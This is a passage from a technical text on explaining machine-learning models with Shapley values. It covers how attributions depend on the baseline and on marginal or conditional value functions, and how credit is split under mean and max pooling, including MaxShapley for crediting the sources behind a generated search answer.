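Even the size of the joint contribution depends on how one writes the model. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can move freely between single-feature terms and interactions. The same function is

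$$f = -1 + (x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) = 3 + 2(x_1 - 1) + 2(x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1).$$

Each version corresponds to a different value for absent features, namely the value at which its terms become zero.

| Absent features set to | Constant | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 and 6 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 and 5 |

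Every row adds up to 11. Unlike the models that differ under concurvity, the rows all describe the same function on all inputs, so no further data or test runs could show which row is right. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a plain product, like the multiplying head in the toy case. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the split from 1/2 each to 0 and 1.

Lengerich and colleagues propose choosing the version whose interactions contain only what the single-feature terms cannot express. Their method, purification, works on any model whose interactions form a table of values, such as a tree-based model. It subtracts the average of each row and column from the interaction table, adds it to the matching single-feature term, and repeats this until every average is zero. It then centres the single-feature terms.

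The logical AND of two yes-or-no features is 1 only if both are 1. It can be written as a pure interaction, using a table with 0, 0 in the first row and 0, 1 in the second. If all four combinations are equally common, the row averages are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves 0, 0 and −0.5, 0.5. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, 0.25. When both features are 1, the output of 1 is now the sum of a constant of 0.25, a term of 0.25 for each feature and an interaction of 0.25, so the interaction accounts for only a quarter of the output instead of all of it.

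The purified effects depend on the averages in the data. If the features in the earlier example are independent, the first row of the table is the purified version when they average 0, and the third row is when they average 1. On real datasets, Lengerich and colleagues found that effects before and after purification could contradict each other, even though the predictions were identical.

Training can also impose a choice of split. DNAMite fits the single-feature curves first, freezes them, then fits interactions to the remaining error. The insurance model instead requires the product of a feature's own term and any interaction involving it to average zero.

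### From Shapley values to additive models and back

The match between the table's rows and its Shapley values is an instance of a general result. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start from the value function $v(S)$, the output that counts as the model's answer when only the features in $S$ are present. It must depend on those features alone and equal the model's output when all features are present. Any such function determines an additive model with interactions, whose terms are

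$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

For one feature this is $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. For a pair it is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$, the part of the joint output that the separate effects do not explain. In the first row of the table, that is 11 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 6. The Shapley value of feature $i$ then divides every interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

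Conversely, given any way of writing the model as a sum of terms and interactions, we can define a value function $v$ by adding up the terms that involve only features in $S$, and this value function leads back to the same decomposition. Choosing what "absent" means is therefore the same as choosing how to split the function. The four Shapley axioms do not determine this choice, because they apply only after someone has chosen $v$.

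The formula also shows that different terms can add up to the same Shapley value. A value of 5 could come from a single-feature term of 5, or from a single-feature term of 2 plus half of an interaction of 6. If a feature has an interaction of 4 with one partner and −4 with another, the two contribute a total of 0 to its Shapley value, even though the model uses the feature in both.

Bordt and von Luxburg address this with n-Shapley values, which report separate contributions for groups of up to $n$ features. With $n = 2$, the explanation shows pairwise interactions and divides only interactions among three or more features. These values recover the model's terms exactly if the model has no interactions above order $n$ and $v$ treats absent features suitably.

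Interactions among many features are hard to measure. In tests on checkerboard patterns, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. With a practical number of samples, they could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely. Using too few samples also produced spurious interactions among smaller groups of features.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

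In practice, explanations often average over many replacements for an absent feature instead of using one fixed value. There are two common ways to do this. Writing $\bar{S}$ for the absent features, the marginal and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

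The marginal version, often called interventional, keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the whole dataset, ignoring any link between present and absent features. The conditional version, often called observational, draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones. If a tall person's weight is absent, the marginal version averages over everyone's weight, while the conditional version averages over the weights of tall people. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

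For an additive model without interactions, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its centred term, even if the features are correlated, so moving constants between curves does not change this value. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with KernelSHAP on a model trained on US census data, and the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Marginal values do not remove the ambiguity caused by concurvity. For the duplicated column, with an average of zero and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, they are 3 and 0 for the model $3x_1$, but 5 and −2 for the model $5x_1 - 2x_2$.

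The conditional Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5 for both models. Either column determines the other, so the expected output rises from 0 to 3 once the first feature is known, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the 3. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs on inputs like those in the data, so they are the same for any two models that give the same outputs on those inputs. This is why $x_2$ gets 1.5 even in a model that doesn't use it.

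The features need not be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a linear model $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with standardised features and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \Bigl(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\beta_2}{2}\Bigr)x_1 - \frac{\rho\beta_1}{2}\,x_2 ,$$

and the same with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$. Take the model $4x_2$, a correlation of 0.5 and an input of (1, 1). Knowing that $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, and so raises the expected output from 0 to 2. Once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ adds nothing. The unused feature gets the average of 2 and 0, which is 1, and the used feature gets the remaining 3.

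Rozenfeld notes that this does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns features that don't change $v$, and $x_1$ does change the expected output. Conditional values also fail to recover the terms of a plain additive model. For $x_1 + x_2$ they are $x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_2 - x_1)$, so each feature's contribution depends on the other's value even though the model has no interaction.

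### The argument over which kind is right

Supporters of marginal values say that explaining a model should mean describing what it computes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends them for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval. Changing a feature that the model doesn't use would not help the applicant, even if that feature has a nonzero conditional Shapley value.

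Rozenfeld gives a causal version of the argument, building on work by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum. Setting one input of a model does not change its other inputs, and the marginal average represents this kind of intervention. The conditional average behaves as if setting one feature also shifted the features correlated with it. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two results, one assuming that the first feature causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional Shapley value treats correlation as causation and is unsound for correlated features.

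The main objection to marginal values is that they require the model's output on inputs that may be impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of an age below 16 combined with a driving licence. Such cases do not appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. With the duplicated column, for example, the four models in the earlier table return 3, 0, 1.5 and 5 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, and the data give no reason to prefer any of these answers. Rozenfeld accepts the problem but considers it a practical one, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. That reply is less convincing if most of the averaged outputs come from impossible inputs.

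Conditional values largely avoid impossible inputs and can also expose proxies. If a lender's model uses a postcode that reveals applicants' ethnicity but does not use ethnicity directly, ethnicity has a marginal value of zero but can have a large conditional value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the refusal of services to certain neighbourhoods, as a case where an investigator would want to find such indirect influence. The same paper describes serious problems with both kinds of value, including that conditional values require a further model of how the features are related. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so software has to approximate it. An error in that approximation changes the explanation even if the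 explained model stays the same.

The causal objection is decisive against reading a conditional value as the effect of changing a feature. It has less force if the value describes how much knowing a feature helps predict the model's output, as in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). Chen and colleagues accept both kinds of value and note that marginal values are much simpler to estimate. An auditor can use marginal values to find which inputs the model uses, and conditional values to check whether its decisions are associated with a characteristic it may not use.

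The "Shapley values" in a report may be either conditional or marginal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional kind as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used tree-model software default to the marginal kind. Readers' preferences do not settle which kind to use. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, which produces even more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal method.

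## Mean pooling: scores relative to the rest of the bag

Under mean pooling, an item affects the output through its score $s_i$ and by adding to the bag size $n$. Even for the simplest model, its contribution therefore depends on whether an "absent" item still counts toward $n$. This choice can change both the size and the sign of the contribution.

### A score divided by n

The mean is usually treated as a sum in which each item contributes $s_i/n$. For the scores 6, 3, 2 and 1, the contributions are 1.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to the output of 3.

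Suppose we remove an item by replacing its score $s_i$ with some value $r$ while keeping $n$ fixed. The sum falls by $s_i - r$, so the output falls by $(s_i - r)/n$. The removal effect therefore equals $s_i/n$ only if $r$ is zero.

The zero point of the item scores is arbitrary unless something outside the data gives it a meaning. Scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1 with no constant give an output of 3, as do scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 with a constant of 1. The last item contributes 0.25 in the first model and 0 in the second. Training on bags of different sizes can't distinguish two such models, though it could under sum pooling. With a linear scoring layer, the difference may depend only on whether the software counts the layer's constant as part of each item score.

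### Relevance propagation through an average

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains a network by starting with its output and distributing that value backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, derive the rule for a layer that averages $N$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$. They write the relevance that arrives at the layer as the average times a constant $c$, then expand this expression around the point where every activation is zero. Activation $j$ receives

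$$R_j = \frac{c}{N}\, a_j .$$

With $c = 1$ this is the score divided by $n$. The rule therefore follows the replacing convention, with zero as the neutral value and $N$ held fixed.

That convention suits the model in their paper, which always averages the outputs of three anomaly detectors. Kauffmann and colleagues standardise each detector's scores to average zero over the training examples, so a score of zero means "as unusual as a typical training example".

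*ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar convention in software that approximates Shapley values. It compares the input with a reference input and treats average pooling as a linear step, spreading the incoming gradient equally over the pooled positions. For a plain mean of item scores, an item's contribution is then $(s_i - r_i)/n$, where $r_i$ is the score of the same position in the reference input. The paper's tests used an all-zero reference input, but $r_i$ may still be nonzero.

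### Dropping an item

If the item leaves the bag, the remaining scores add up to $nF(B) - s_i$ and there are $n-1$ of them. Writing $\bar{s}$ for the mean of the full bag, the removal effect is

$$R_i = \bar{s} - \frac{n\bar{s} - s_i}{n-1} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{n-1} .$$

The table compares the two kinds of removal for the example bag, whose output is 3.

| Item score | Output after replacing with 0 | Effect | Output after dropping | Effect |
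|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 3.67 | −0.67 |

Dropping the item scored 1 raises the output, even though its score is positive. If the decision threshold were 3.5, dropping it would change the decision from negative to positive, but a heat map of $s_i/n$ would show the item as weak support for the positive class.

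Removal effects under dropping always add up to zero, because deviations from a mean do. They therefore cannot serve as shares of the output. Their advantage is that adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged, so the two models with different zero points have the same removal effects.

Dropping an item has the same effect as replacing its score with the mean of the other items' scores, $m_i$, and keeping $n$. The removal effect is therefore $(s_i - m_i)/n$. For the item scored 6, the others average 2, so the effect is (6 − 2)/4 = 1. The two conventions differ only in whether they compare the item's score with zero or with $m_i$.

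Whether to drop an item or replace it depends on how it could really go missing. If the software rejected a blurred patch, the slide would have one patch fewer, so dropping fits that case. If one of three detectors detected nothing unusual, there would still be three numbers to average, so replacing fits better.

### The Shapley value of an average

To find the Shapley value under dropping, let the empty bag be worth zero and let the items arrive in random order. An item is equally likely to take any of the $n$ positions. If it arrives first, the output rises from 0 to $s_i$. If it arrives in position $k$, it joins $k-1$ items with some mean $M$, and the output changes by

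$$\frac{(k-1)M + s_i}{k} - M = \frac{s_i - M}{k} .$$

Averaged over all orders, $M$ equals $m_i$. Adding up the positions and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[s_i + (H_n - 1)(s_i - m_i)\Bigr], \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} .$$

For four items, $H_4$ is about 2.08. The item with score 6 gets (6 + 1.083 × 4)/4 = 2.58, and the others get 0.75, 0.14 and −0.47. The four values add up to 3, as efficiency requires.

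*Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (Khani and Assent, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to explain running averages in data streams. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (Standke and Kimelfeld, 2025) had independently derived it for database queries, although Khani and Assent point out that the printed version has a sign error that would violate efficiency.

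Because $(s_i - m_i)/n$ is the removal effect, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{s_i}{n} + (H_n - 1)\,R_i .$$

For the item scored 1, this is 0.25 − 1.083 × 0.67 = −0.47. Khani and Assent similarly split the value into a "share" and a weighted "lift" that measures distance from the mean. They recommend reporting both because the shares alone don't show whether an item raises or lowers the average, and the lifts alone add up to zero whatever the average is.

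If absent items are instead replaced with zero, the model is a plain sum of the terms $s_i/n$, and each item's Shapley value equals its term. Two tools that both report "Shapley values" could therefore give the item scored 6 different contributions, 1.5 and 2.58, for the same model and bag.

Both versions appear in research on data valuation, which measures how much each training example helps a model. A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $K$ training examples most similar to a new case and takes the share of them with a given label as that label's probability. An earlier method by Jia and colleagues divided the number of matching neighbours by $K$ even when fewer than $K$ examples were present, which counts the missing ones as zeros. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, object that this is not the probability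 the classifier would give, and instead divide by the number of neighbours present. When all $n$ examples are neighbours and $K = n$, the earlier method gives $s_i/n$ and theirs gives the formula with $H_n$, apart from the value of the empty set.

They set that value to the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/2 with two classes. In general, if the empty bag is worth $v_0$ instead of zero, every item's Shapley value falls by $v_0/n$. The differences between items stay the same, but a small positive value can become negative.

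Wang and Jia tested both versions by flipping 10% of the training labels in 13 datasets and using low values to find the flipped examples. Their version raised the F1 score on some datasets, by at most 0.034, and left it unchanged on the rest. This is weak evidence about how much the convention matters for a mean over a whole bag, because with $K = 5$ the two versions differ only for subsets of fewer than five examples.

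The short formula also requires equal weights, because the denominator of a weighted average depends on which items are present, not just how many. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) handles this by grouping subsets with the same total weight, which share a denominator.

### Dilution in longer bags

The same strong item counts for less in a longer bag. In the table, one item scores 6 and the others average 2.

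| Bag size | Output | $s/n$ | Removal effect (dropping) | Shapley value (dropping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 2.01 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

All three contributions shrink as the bag grows, the Shapley value more slowly than the others, so none of them can be compared between bags of different sizes. For example, an item scored 1 in a bag of four has an $s/n$ of 0.25, which is larger than the $s/n$ of an item scored 6 in the longest bag.

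Dilution can also change the decision. Suppose a slide has ten tumour patches scoring 5 each, every healthy patch scores −1, and a positive mean indicates cancer. With 40 healthy patches, the mean is 0.2 and the slide is classified as positive. With 90, the mean is −0.4 and the model misses the same tumour. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes this failure in tissue slides, where many negative patches can overshadow a few positive ones. The ten tumour patches still have the highest scores on the slide, so a heat map would highlight them even though the model classifies the slide as negative.

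If a bag grows but its composition stays the same, the output is not diluted, but Shapley values still depend on the bag's size. If the example bag contains each item 100 times, the mean is still 3. Under the $s/n$ reading, the items scored 6 together contribute 1.5 in both bags. Their total Shapley value, though, rises from 2.58 to 5.69, and the total for the items scored 1 falls from −0.47 to −2.54.

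The reason is the factor $H_n - 1$, which grows roughly like the logarithm of $n$. In a study of 2.9 million New York taxi trips, Khani and Assent report a group with an attribution of $63 when the average being explained was $44. They advise against comparing such values between windows of very different sizes. The effect is mild for moderate differences in size. The weight on the lift differs by about 10% between slides of 795 and 1,462 patches.

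### Which number to report

An explanation of a mean-pooled model can show the raw score, the score divided by $n$, or the score's distance from the mean, and these measure different things.

| Reported number | Values for 6, 3, 2, 1 | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | What would the model output for a bag with only this item? |
| $s/n$ | 1.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 3 | How far would the output fall if this score became zero and $n$ stayed the same? |
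| $s - \bar{s}$ | 3, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | Does this item pull the average up or down? |

Early and colleagues' "Single" method computes the raw score by running the model on each item alone. It is the only one of the three scores that stays the same when the rest of the bag changes, provided the encoder processes each item separately. This makes it the natural choice for comparing patches from different slides, but it does not measure how much a patch mattered to its own slide's result.

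The distance from the mean has the same sign as the removal effect under dropping and is $n-1$ times as large. This makes it easier to read in long bags, where removal effects are tiny. But it also depends on the other items in the bag. An item scored 6 gets 3 in the example bag and −2 in a bag that averages 8.

Within one bag, all three numbers rank the items in the same order, and so do the removal effects and Shapley values. Heat maps often erase the remaining differences by rescaling the numbers on each image so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, as Ilse and colleagues do. The example bag then becomes 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 whichever number is used, and a viewer can't tell whether the palest patch weakly supported the decision or counted against it.

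### When a mean is the right model

Mean pooling fits when the target is a proportion or an average, such as the share of a tissue sample that is tumour. If four of ten patches are tumour and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.4. Each tumour patch accounts for 0.1 of the mean, and the healthy patches account for none of it.

The effects of removing a patch also make sense here. Removing one tumour patch lowers the share to 0.33, and removing one healthy patch raises it to 0.44. A healthy patch has a negative effect because it lowers the proportion. Dilution is therefore correct, as long as $n$ counts only patches of tissue. If the software mistook ten patches of blank glass for tissue, the result would halve to 0.2.

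A mean is a less natural choice when a single positive item should make the whole bag positive. Ilse and colleagues call it a bad way to combine item scores but accept that it can work for item vectors. They built bags of about ten handwritten digits and labelled a bag positive if it contained a 9. With 500 training bags, averaging the items' probabilities gave an AUC of 0.712, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. Taking the maximum probability gave 0.986, and averaging the item vectors gave 0.984.

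The vector version also used a mean and succeeded, so the mean alone did not cause the problem. After averaging, that network applied only a linear layer and a conversion to a probability, so it was equivalent to averaging the items' logits. One 9 among ten digits can raise an average of probabilities by at most 0.1, but its logit has no upper limit and can be high enough to outweigh the other nine digits. Both versions were trained under a rule that gives all items equal responsibility for the bag's error, as *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) notes, so this rule does not explain the difference between them.

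The ranking was less consistent on real tissue. Averaging probabilities gave a higher AUC than taking the maximum on 58 breast cancer images (0.719 against 0.612), but a lower one on 100 colon cancer images (0.866 against 0.914). Averaging vectors gave a higher AUC than either method on both datasets, 0.796 for breast and 0.940 for colon. The classifier after the average was again linear, so the item logits of these more accurate models could be displayed, and all the formulas for the mean apply on the logit scale.

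## Max pooling: one winner and hidden runners-up

For the scores 6, 3, 2 and 1, max pooling outputs 6, and the output stays at 6 if the second score rises to 4 or falls to −100. The other scores still determine what the output would be without the first item, so giving that item all the credit would be misleading.

### Three ways to credit one maximum

| Attribution | Values for 6, 3, 2, 1 | Total | Question it answers |
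|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the winner | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | Whose score became the output? |
| Removal effect | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | How far would the output fall if only this item were missing? |
| Shapley value | 4.08, 1.08, 0.58, 0.25 | 6 | How much does this item add on average, if the items arrive in random order? |

Tracing assigns the whole output to the item with the highest score. Multiplying each score by its gradient does the same, giving 6, 0, 0 and 0, because the gradient is 1 for the top item and 0 for the others. These gradients also mean that only the top item's score gets a training signal. Crediting only the top item suits a pathologist who wants to see the patch behind a result.

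The removal effect of the top item is its lead over the runner-up, here 6 − 3 = 3. It is useful to someone who suspects that the top patch is a scanning fault and wants to know how much of the result would remain without it. The Shapley value also gives credit to the runners-up, because each of them would be the maximum in some smaller bags.

None of the three is needed to predict a decision, because the output exceeds a threshold whenever at least one item's score does. With a threshold of 2.5, the items scored 6 and 3 are each enough for a positive decision, and only removing both would reverse it. This is clear from the raw scores, but a reader might conclude from the second item's Shapley value of 1.08 that it was not enough on its own.

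### Sharing the steps

Game theorists have studied the same calculation since 1973 as the airport problem. For example, four aircraft need runways of length 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the airport must build the longest. The cost of each unit of runway is split equally among the aircraft that need it. All four share the cost of the first unit, three share the second, two share the third, and the largest aircraft is charged for all of the last three.

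Max pooling works the same way if we split the output into steps from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 6. When items arrive in random order, the first item to reach a step adds it to the output, and later items add nothing to that step. If $k$ items reach the step, each is equally likely to arrive first, so each gets $1/k$ of it. The item scored 1 gets 1/4, and the item scored 2 gets 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58. The item scored 3 gets 1/2 more than that, for a total of 1.08, and the item scored 6 gets another 3, for a total of 4.08.

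With the scores sorted so that $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and $s_{(0)} = 0$, the item in position $r$ has the Shapley value

$$\phi_{(r)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_{(\ell)} - s_{(\ell-1)}}{n-\ell+1} .$$

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proves this by representing each item as an interval from 0 to its score, so the maximum is the length of their union. Sorting the scores takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and one pass through the sorted list completes the calculation. An earlier routine in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) took time proportional to $n^2$. Both are fast compared with the general case. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for neural networks.

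These values also depend on bag size. Adding items scored 0 changes nothing, because they reach no step. Adding four items scored 1 lowers the top item's value by only 0.125, because eight items now share the first step instead of four. Duplicating the whole bag halves every item's value. A strong patch therefore keeps most of its credit on a slide full of weak patches, unlike under mean pooling, but it loses credit to other strong patches.

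### Ties and redundant evidence

If the second score rises to 6, the bag becomes 6, 6, 2 and 1. Removing either top item leaves the other, so every removal effect is zero although the output is 6. The Shapley values are 2.58, 2.58, 0.58 and 0.25, because the two top items share the increase from 2 to 6 equally. Tracing gives 6 to whichever top item the software picks.

Near-ties cause a similar problem. If the top two scores are 6 and 5.99, tracing attributes the whole output to the first item, but changing either score by 0.02 can shift all of it to the second. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) lists continuity among the properties an attribution should have, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions. Tracing lacks this property, but Shapley values have it. If the other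 scores are still 2 and 1, the top two items get Shapley values of 2.59 and 2.58.

An item can therefore matter even if removing it does not change the output. Suppose two patches contain ink from a pathologist's pen, and the model wrongly scores each of them 6. An auditor who removes one patch at a time will find no effect and may conclude that ink does not affect the output. Removing both patches lowers the output from 6 to 2. This redundancy is likely on slides, where one tumour can cover many similar patches.

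The remedy is to remove items in groups, for instance from the highest score downwards. The output is always the highest score left, so if each score depends only on its own item, the auditor can read the results off the sorted scores. Otherwise, the auditor has to rerun the model. The same precaution applies to a language-model probe (a small classifier on the model's internal activations) that judges a text by its highest-scoring token.

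Shapley values alone do not show redundancy either. An item that scores 2.58 and is alone in its bag has the same Shapley value as each of the tied items, but removing it would eliminate the whole output. Reporting the removal effect next to the Shapley value distinguishes the two cases.

### Negative scores and the empty bag

The airport picture applies only if scores are non-negative and an empty bag has a value of zero. The second condition is a convention from game theory. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes it in the definition of a game. Setting the empty bag to zero can be a poor choice for logits, because all the scores in a healthy slide may be negative.

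Take the scores −1, −2, −3 and −6, for which the output is −1. The table gives their Shapley values under three conventions.

| What "absent" means | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, empty bag worth 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Score replaced with 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Dropped, empty bag worth −10 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

In the first row, the item scored −6 has the largest value in magnitude, although it cannot change the output once any other item is present. Its value comes entirely from the quarter of orders in which it arrives first and takes the output from 0 to −6. In the second row, every incomplete bag contains a zero, which exceeds all the real scores, so only the last item to arrive changes the output. All four items therefore get the same value, whatever their scores.

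In the third row, the empty bag has a value below every score, which avoids both problems. As with mean pooling, changing that value shifts every item's Shapley value by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the sizes and signs can change.

Probabilities have a natural floor of 0, because no probability is lower and a bag with no items contains no positive item. Switching to probabilities made exact Shapley values hard to compute under sum pooling, but not under max pooling, because the conversion preserves order and the highest logit therefore gives the highest probability. The logits 6, 3, 2 and 1 become 0.998, 0.953, 0.881 and 0.731, and their Shapley values are 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18.

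The top item's share of the total is then 31%, compared with 68% on the logit scale. High logits become similar probabilities, and the empty bag now has a probability of 0 instead of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0. Any report of Shapley values for a max-pooled model therefore needs to state both the scale and the empty bag's value.

### Crediting the sources of a generated answer

Patel and colleagues developed their method to divide credit among websites. A generative search engine retrieves documents and has a language model write an answer from them, so fewer readers visit the original sites. Before search companies can pay publishers according to their contributions, someone has to measure those contributions.

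Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model split the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set $I$ of sources is

$$U(I) = \sum_{j} w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij} ,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is source $i$'s score for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight. An empty set is worth zero. By the additivity axiom, a source's Shapley value is the weighted sum of its values in the separate max games. For $m$ sources and $n$ key points, this takes time proportional to $nm \log m$ once the language model has produced the scores.

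Suppose an answer has two equally weighted points. Source A fully supports the first, C supports it at 0.7, and B fully supports the second. The removal effects are 0.15 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The Shapley values are 0.325, 0.5 and 0.175, which add up to 1. C gets credit here because its evidence would have mattered had A been missing.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, with six candidate sources per question. They compared its results with human labels of relevant sources and with brute-force Shapley values, which required a new answer, graded by a language model, for every subset of sources. On the MuSiQUE dataset, MaxShapley's overlap with the human labels was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the brute-force method. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens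 as MaxShapley for similar quality.

Removal effects did much worse than MaxShapley on HotPotQA. Their overlap with the human labels was 0.52, while MaxShapley averaged 0.83 on a 30-question sample from that dataset. Agreement with the brute-force ranking was strong on MuSiQUE and HotPotQA but only moderate on MS MARCO, whose sources are messier. The brute-force values are an unreliable standard, because the grading model consistently gave 0.3 to one answer and 1.0 to another with the same meaning.

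These tests measured which sources ranked highest and in what order. They did not measure the sizes of the values, which payments would depend on. The values are exact for the formula above, but the formula is a model of how sources help, and the search engine may not use its sources that way.

Taking a maximum assumes that a second source adds nothing once one source fully supports a point. Patel and colleagues regard this as a conservative default for identifying which sources suffice, and note that it avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates. Taking a maximum also assumes that sources never combine to support a single point. If two documents each contain half of the needed information, the pair scores no higher than the better document alone.

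Duplicates can still change how credit is divided. If two publishers fully support the only key point, each gets 1/2. If one of them publishes a copy of its document and the engine retrieves that too, each document gets 1/3, so the publisher with the copy gets 2/3. The total stays at 1, but the other publisher loses a third of its payment. Removing duplicates before scoring would prevent this.

For cases where independent confirmation is valuable, Patel and colleagues suggest a variant. A level of support reached by $t$ sources counts $1 + \lambda(t-1)$ times instead of once, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a single point, each source's value then works out as

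$$\phi_i = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_i^{\max} ,$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $\phi_i^{\max}$ its value in the max game. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives sum pooling and $\lambda = 0$ gives max pooling. Copies would then raise the total as well, so this variant makes removing duplicates more important.

### A separate maximum in every coordinate

Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, so it turns the item vectors (6, 0), (3, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 1) into (6, 5). This result matches no single item, because the 6 comes from the first item and the 5 from the second.

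If the head is linear and the coordinates are non-negative, additivity again lets us compute the Shapley values for each coordinate separately and add them up using the head's weights. If both weights are 1, the output is 11, and the four items get 4.08, 4.92, 1.42 and 0.58. The second item gets the most because it has the largest value in one coordinate and the second largest in the other. A non-linear head can combine the coordinates in ways that this calculation does not capture.

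Reiter, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Multi-Modal Sets*, propose a simpler measure for models that combine different kinds of input, such as a whole image, detected faces and text. They count how many coordinates each kind of input wins and treat the count as its importance. They inspected selected examples and found most of the results reasonable. For instance, faces got no importance in a beer advertisement where the actor's face was barely visible.

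An item that wins no coordinates has a removal effect of zero whatever the head does, because dropping it leaves the pooled vector unchanged. As with single scores, the item may still be a close runner-up. Replacing it with a vector of zeros could change the pooled vector, because the encoders in this model can produce negative values, and a zero would win any coordinate where all the other items' values are negative.

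Positive counts are much harder to interpret. Counting takes place before the head, so the counts are the same for every class the model predicts. A coordinate with zero weight in the head counts as much as a decisive one, and a coordinate that lowers the output counts as support. Winning a coordinate by 0.01 also counts as much as winning it by 10. Objects have more chances to win than the whole image does, because an image can contain up to ten detected objects but has only one whole-image vector.

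Reiter and colleagues present max pooling as the interpretable choice, though sometimes a less accurate one. On 327 advertisements, their best sum-pooled model classified 76.7% correctly, compared with 71.6% for max pooling with the same inputs. On a larger film dataset, max pooling gave the best results by a small margin.

### Rules for max layers in explanation software

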